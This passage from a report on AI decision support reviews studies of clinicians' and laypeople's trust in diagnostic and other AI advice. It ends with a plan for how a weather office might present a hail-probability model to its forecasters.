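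Everyone in the study answered first, so the study can't show whether committing to an answer made them stubborn. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, so some of them may have ignored it under any design. Forcing doctors to answer first is a remedy for over-reliance, so a hospital should find out whether its doctors rely on the AI too much before slowing them down.

Patients' reactions may be another reason for doctors to answer first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (August 2026), people read descriptions of imaginary consultations. They disliked doctors' use of diagnostic AI unless the doctor had made an independent assessment before looking at the output.

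### Stating what a model can't do

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about a model's limits makes them more careful, using 418 laypeople in the United Kingdom and a model that detects melanoma.

One group got a basic introduction. Three others also saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or one of each. The last group saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated 15 predictions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap.

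The people who had learned about the limits trusted the individual predictions slightly more than those given the basic introduction, with average ratings of 73 and 67 out of 100. The warning may not have caused this, because they had also seen the two examples, and their trust didn't clearly differ from that of the group that saw the same examples without the warning. The warning did not make people noticeably more cautious, although a check showed that they had taken it in.

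It also gave them little to act on, because they learned that the model was sensitive to blur and brightness in general but could not tell which of the 15 predictions a small change would have reversed. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiment, the red message beside the unusual apartment pointed out what was odd about it, and people did change their estimates. A note on a particular picture saying that it is blurred is probably more useful than a sentence about blurred pictures in an introduction.

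People's trust depended more on which 15 predictions they saw than on what they had read beforehand. Their trust did not become more accurate with practice, but this was a weak test of whether experience helps, because people saw only 15 predictions and Ventura and colleagues never told them which were correct.

Anik and Bunt suggest, but haven't tested, labelling the explanation as well as the model. A description of training data could include a note that it helps readers judge which cases the data cover but can't confirm any single prediction.

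When information is missing, people may assume the best. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a July 2026 study of physicians, didn't tell participants whether its AI was experimental or validated. The researchers think participants probably assumed that it had been validated and made no errors. A forecaster who opens a prototype on the same screen as an operational product could make the same assumption, and labelling the map "experimental" would correct it.

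### Different readers

A display could also vary with the person reading it. The difficulty is in knowing which differences between people matter.

The explanation a reader needs may depend on their expertise in the exact task. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Everyone received a written diagnosis, with or without a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency doctors by 5.7%. The radiologists' accuracy improved by 3.4%, which could have been due to chance.

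The study is weaker evidence of a difference between the two groups than its title implies. The improvements of 5.7% and 3.4% are not far apart, and the radiologists had less room to improve because they were usually right already. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help the radiologists too. All the advice was correct, so anything that made doctors follow it more would have raised their accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether the marks would have helped the internal and emergency doctors reject a wrong diagnosis.

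Personality looks less promising. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing most helped people with a high need for cognition, the psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys mental effort. The three measures in the psychiatric experiment also did worst among people who scored low on it. However, in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between high and low scorers among 288 online participants who judged loan applications with an AI's help.

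Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less in complex tasks. It may also matter mainly when a design demands effort, since they showed the AI's advice immediately and used no forcing. Either way, it would be impractical for an employer to give forecasters a personality test to decide how many charts they see.

The loan experiment also suggests that readers' preferences shouldn't be the only basis for choosing an explanation. Participants found counterfactuals, which list changes that would have reversed the decision, harder to understand than other explanations, but counterfactuals improved their accuracy overall. Some clinicians Haas and colleagues interviewed also had trouble with counterfactuals.

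A person's job is easier to identify than their personality, and it affects what they can do with an explanation. In Wu and colleagues' study, participants who prescribed treatment wanted to know what was driving the risk so that they could act on it. Staff who coordinated care wanted pictures they could show to patients. One participant imagined a 67% risk divided among its causes, with 15 points for homelessness, so that a social worker could try to find the patient housing. However, housing the patient would not necessarily lower the risk by 15 points. Another participant was "not so interested in the nitty gritty".

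### A plan for the hail model

The table lists what a local weather office might give its forecasters, and when. The third column names the people on whom researchers have tested each item or something similar. "Untested" means the support comes from interviews or reasoning, though some weather offices may have tried these items without publishing the results.

| When | What the forecaster gets | Tested on | Result |
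|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Inputs, training data and test results | Untested | Forecasters asked for them |
| Training | Known failures, with maps from past storms | Untested | Forecasters asked for them |
| Training | Practice on past storms, with the hail reports afterwards | Laypeople | Feedback increased reliance and clearly reduced errors in one of two experiments |
| Training | Her own probability before she sees the model's | Experts and laypeople | Less over-reliance among laypeople; radiologists agreed with the AI less |
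| Forecast screen | The probability map, with other detail behind it | Laypeople | No reliable reduction in load |
| Forecast screen | A one-line warning when today's case is unusual | Laypeople | Moved estimates away from a bad prediction |
| On request | Values of the main inputs beside current observations | Untested | Forecasters asked for the values |
| On request | A SHAP chart for one place | Experts | Doctors followed advice more; unclear whether they judged it better |
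| After a failure | A notice to every office that uses the model | Untested | – |
| After a failure | A shared record of misses and false alarms | Untested | – |

In training, the forecaster would work through perhaps 20 past storms. For each one, she would write down her own estimate of the chance of severe hail, look at the model's, settle on a final figure and then find out whether severe hail fell. The set should include days when the model was badly wrong, or she will learn only that it is usually right. Her answers would also show the office whether she follows the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

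During a storm, the office shouldn't make her record a guess first. She needs the map and, on some days, one line of warning. The line could appear when one of the eight weather simulations is missing, or when the probability is above 45%, since Burke and colleagues' tests supported the corrected figures only up to that level. A warning that the training and test data run only from April to August would be less useful, because it would stay on the screen all winter and people would soon stop noticing it. The office would do better to remove the map in winter until somebody has tested the model on winter storms.

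When the forecaster asks for more detail, she should see the values of the main inputs before the SHAP chart, because she can check those values against the radar in seconds. She will probably ask mostly when she disagrees with the map, so the science and operations officer could also go through the details of a few forecasts each month in which she and the model agreed.

After a failure, the office can't assume that everyone has learned the right lesson. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. If the step that corrects the probabilities stops working and the map overstates the chance of severe hail, the notice should say what broke, how to recognise the fault on the map and what to do until the developers fix it, such as using the Storm Prediction Center's outlook instead. Each notice also needs an expiry date.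 If the office keeps them all, within a few seasons forecasters will have to read through a page of repaired faults to find one that still matters.
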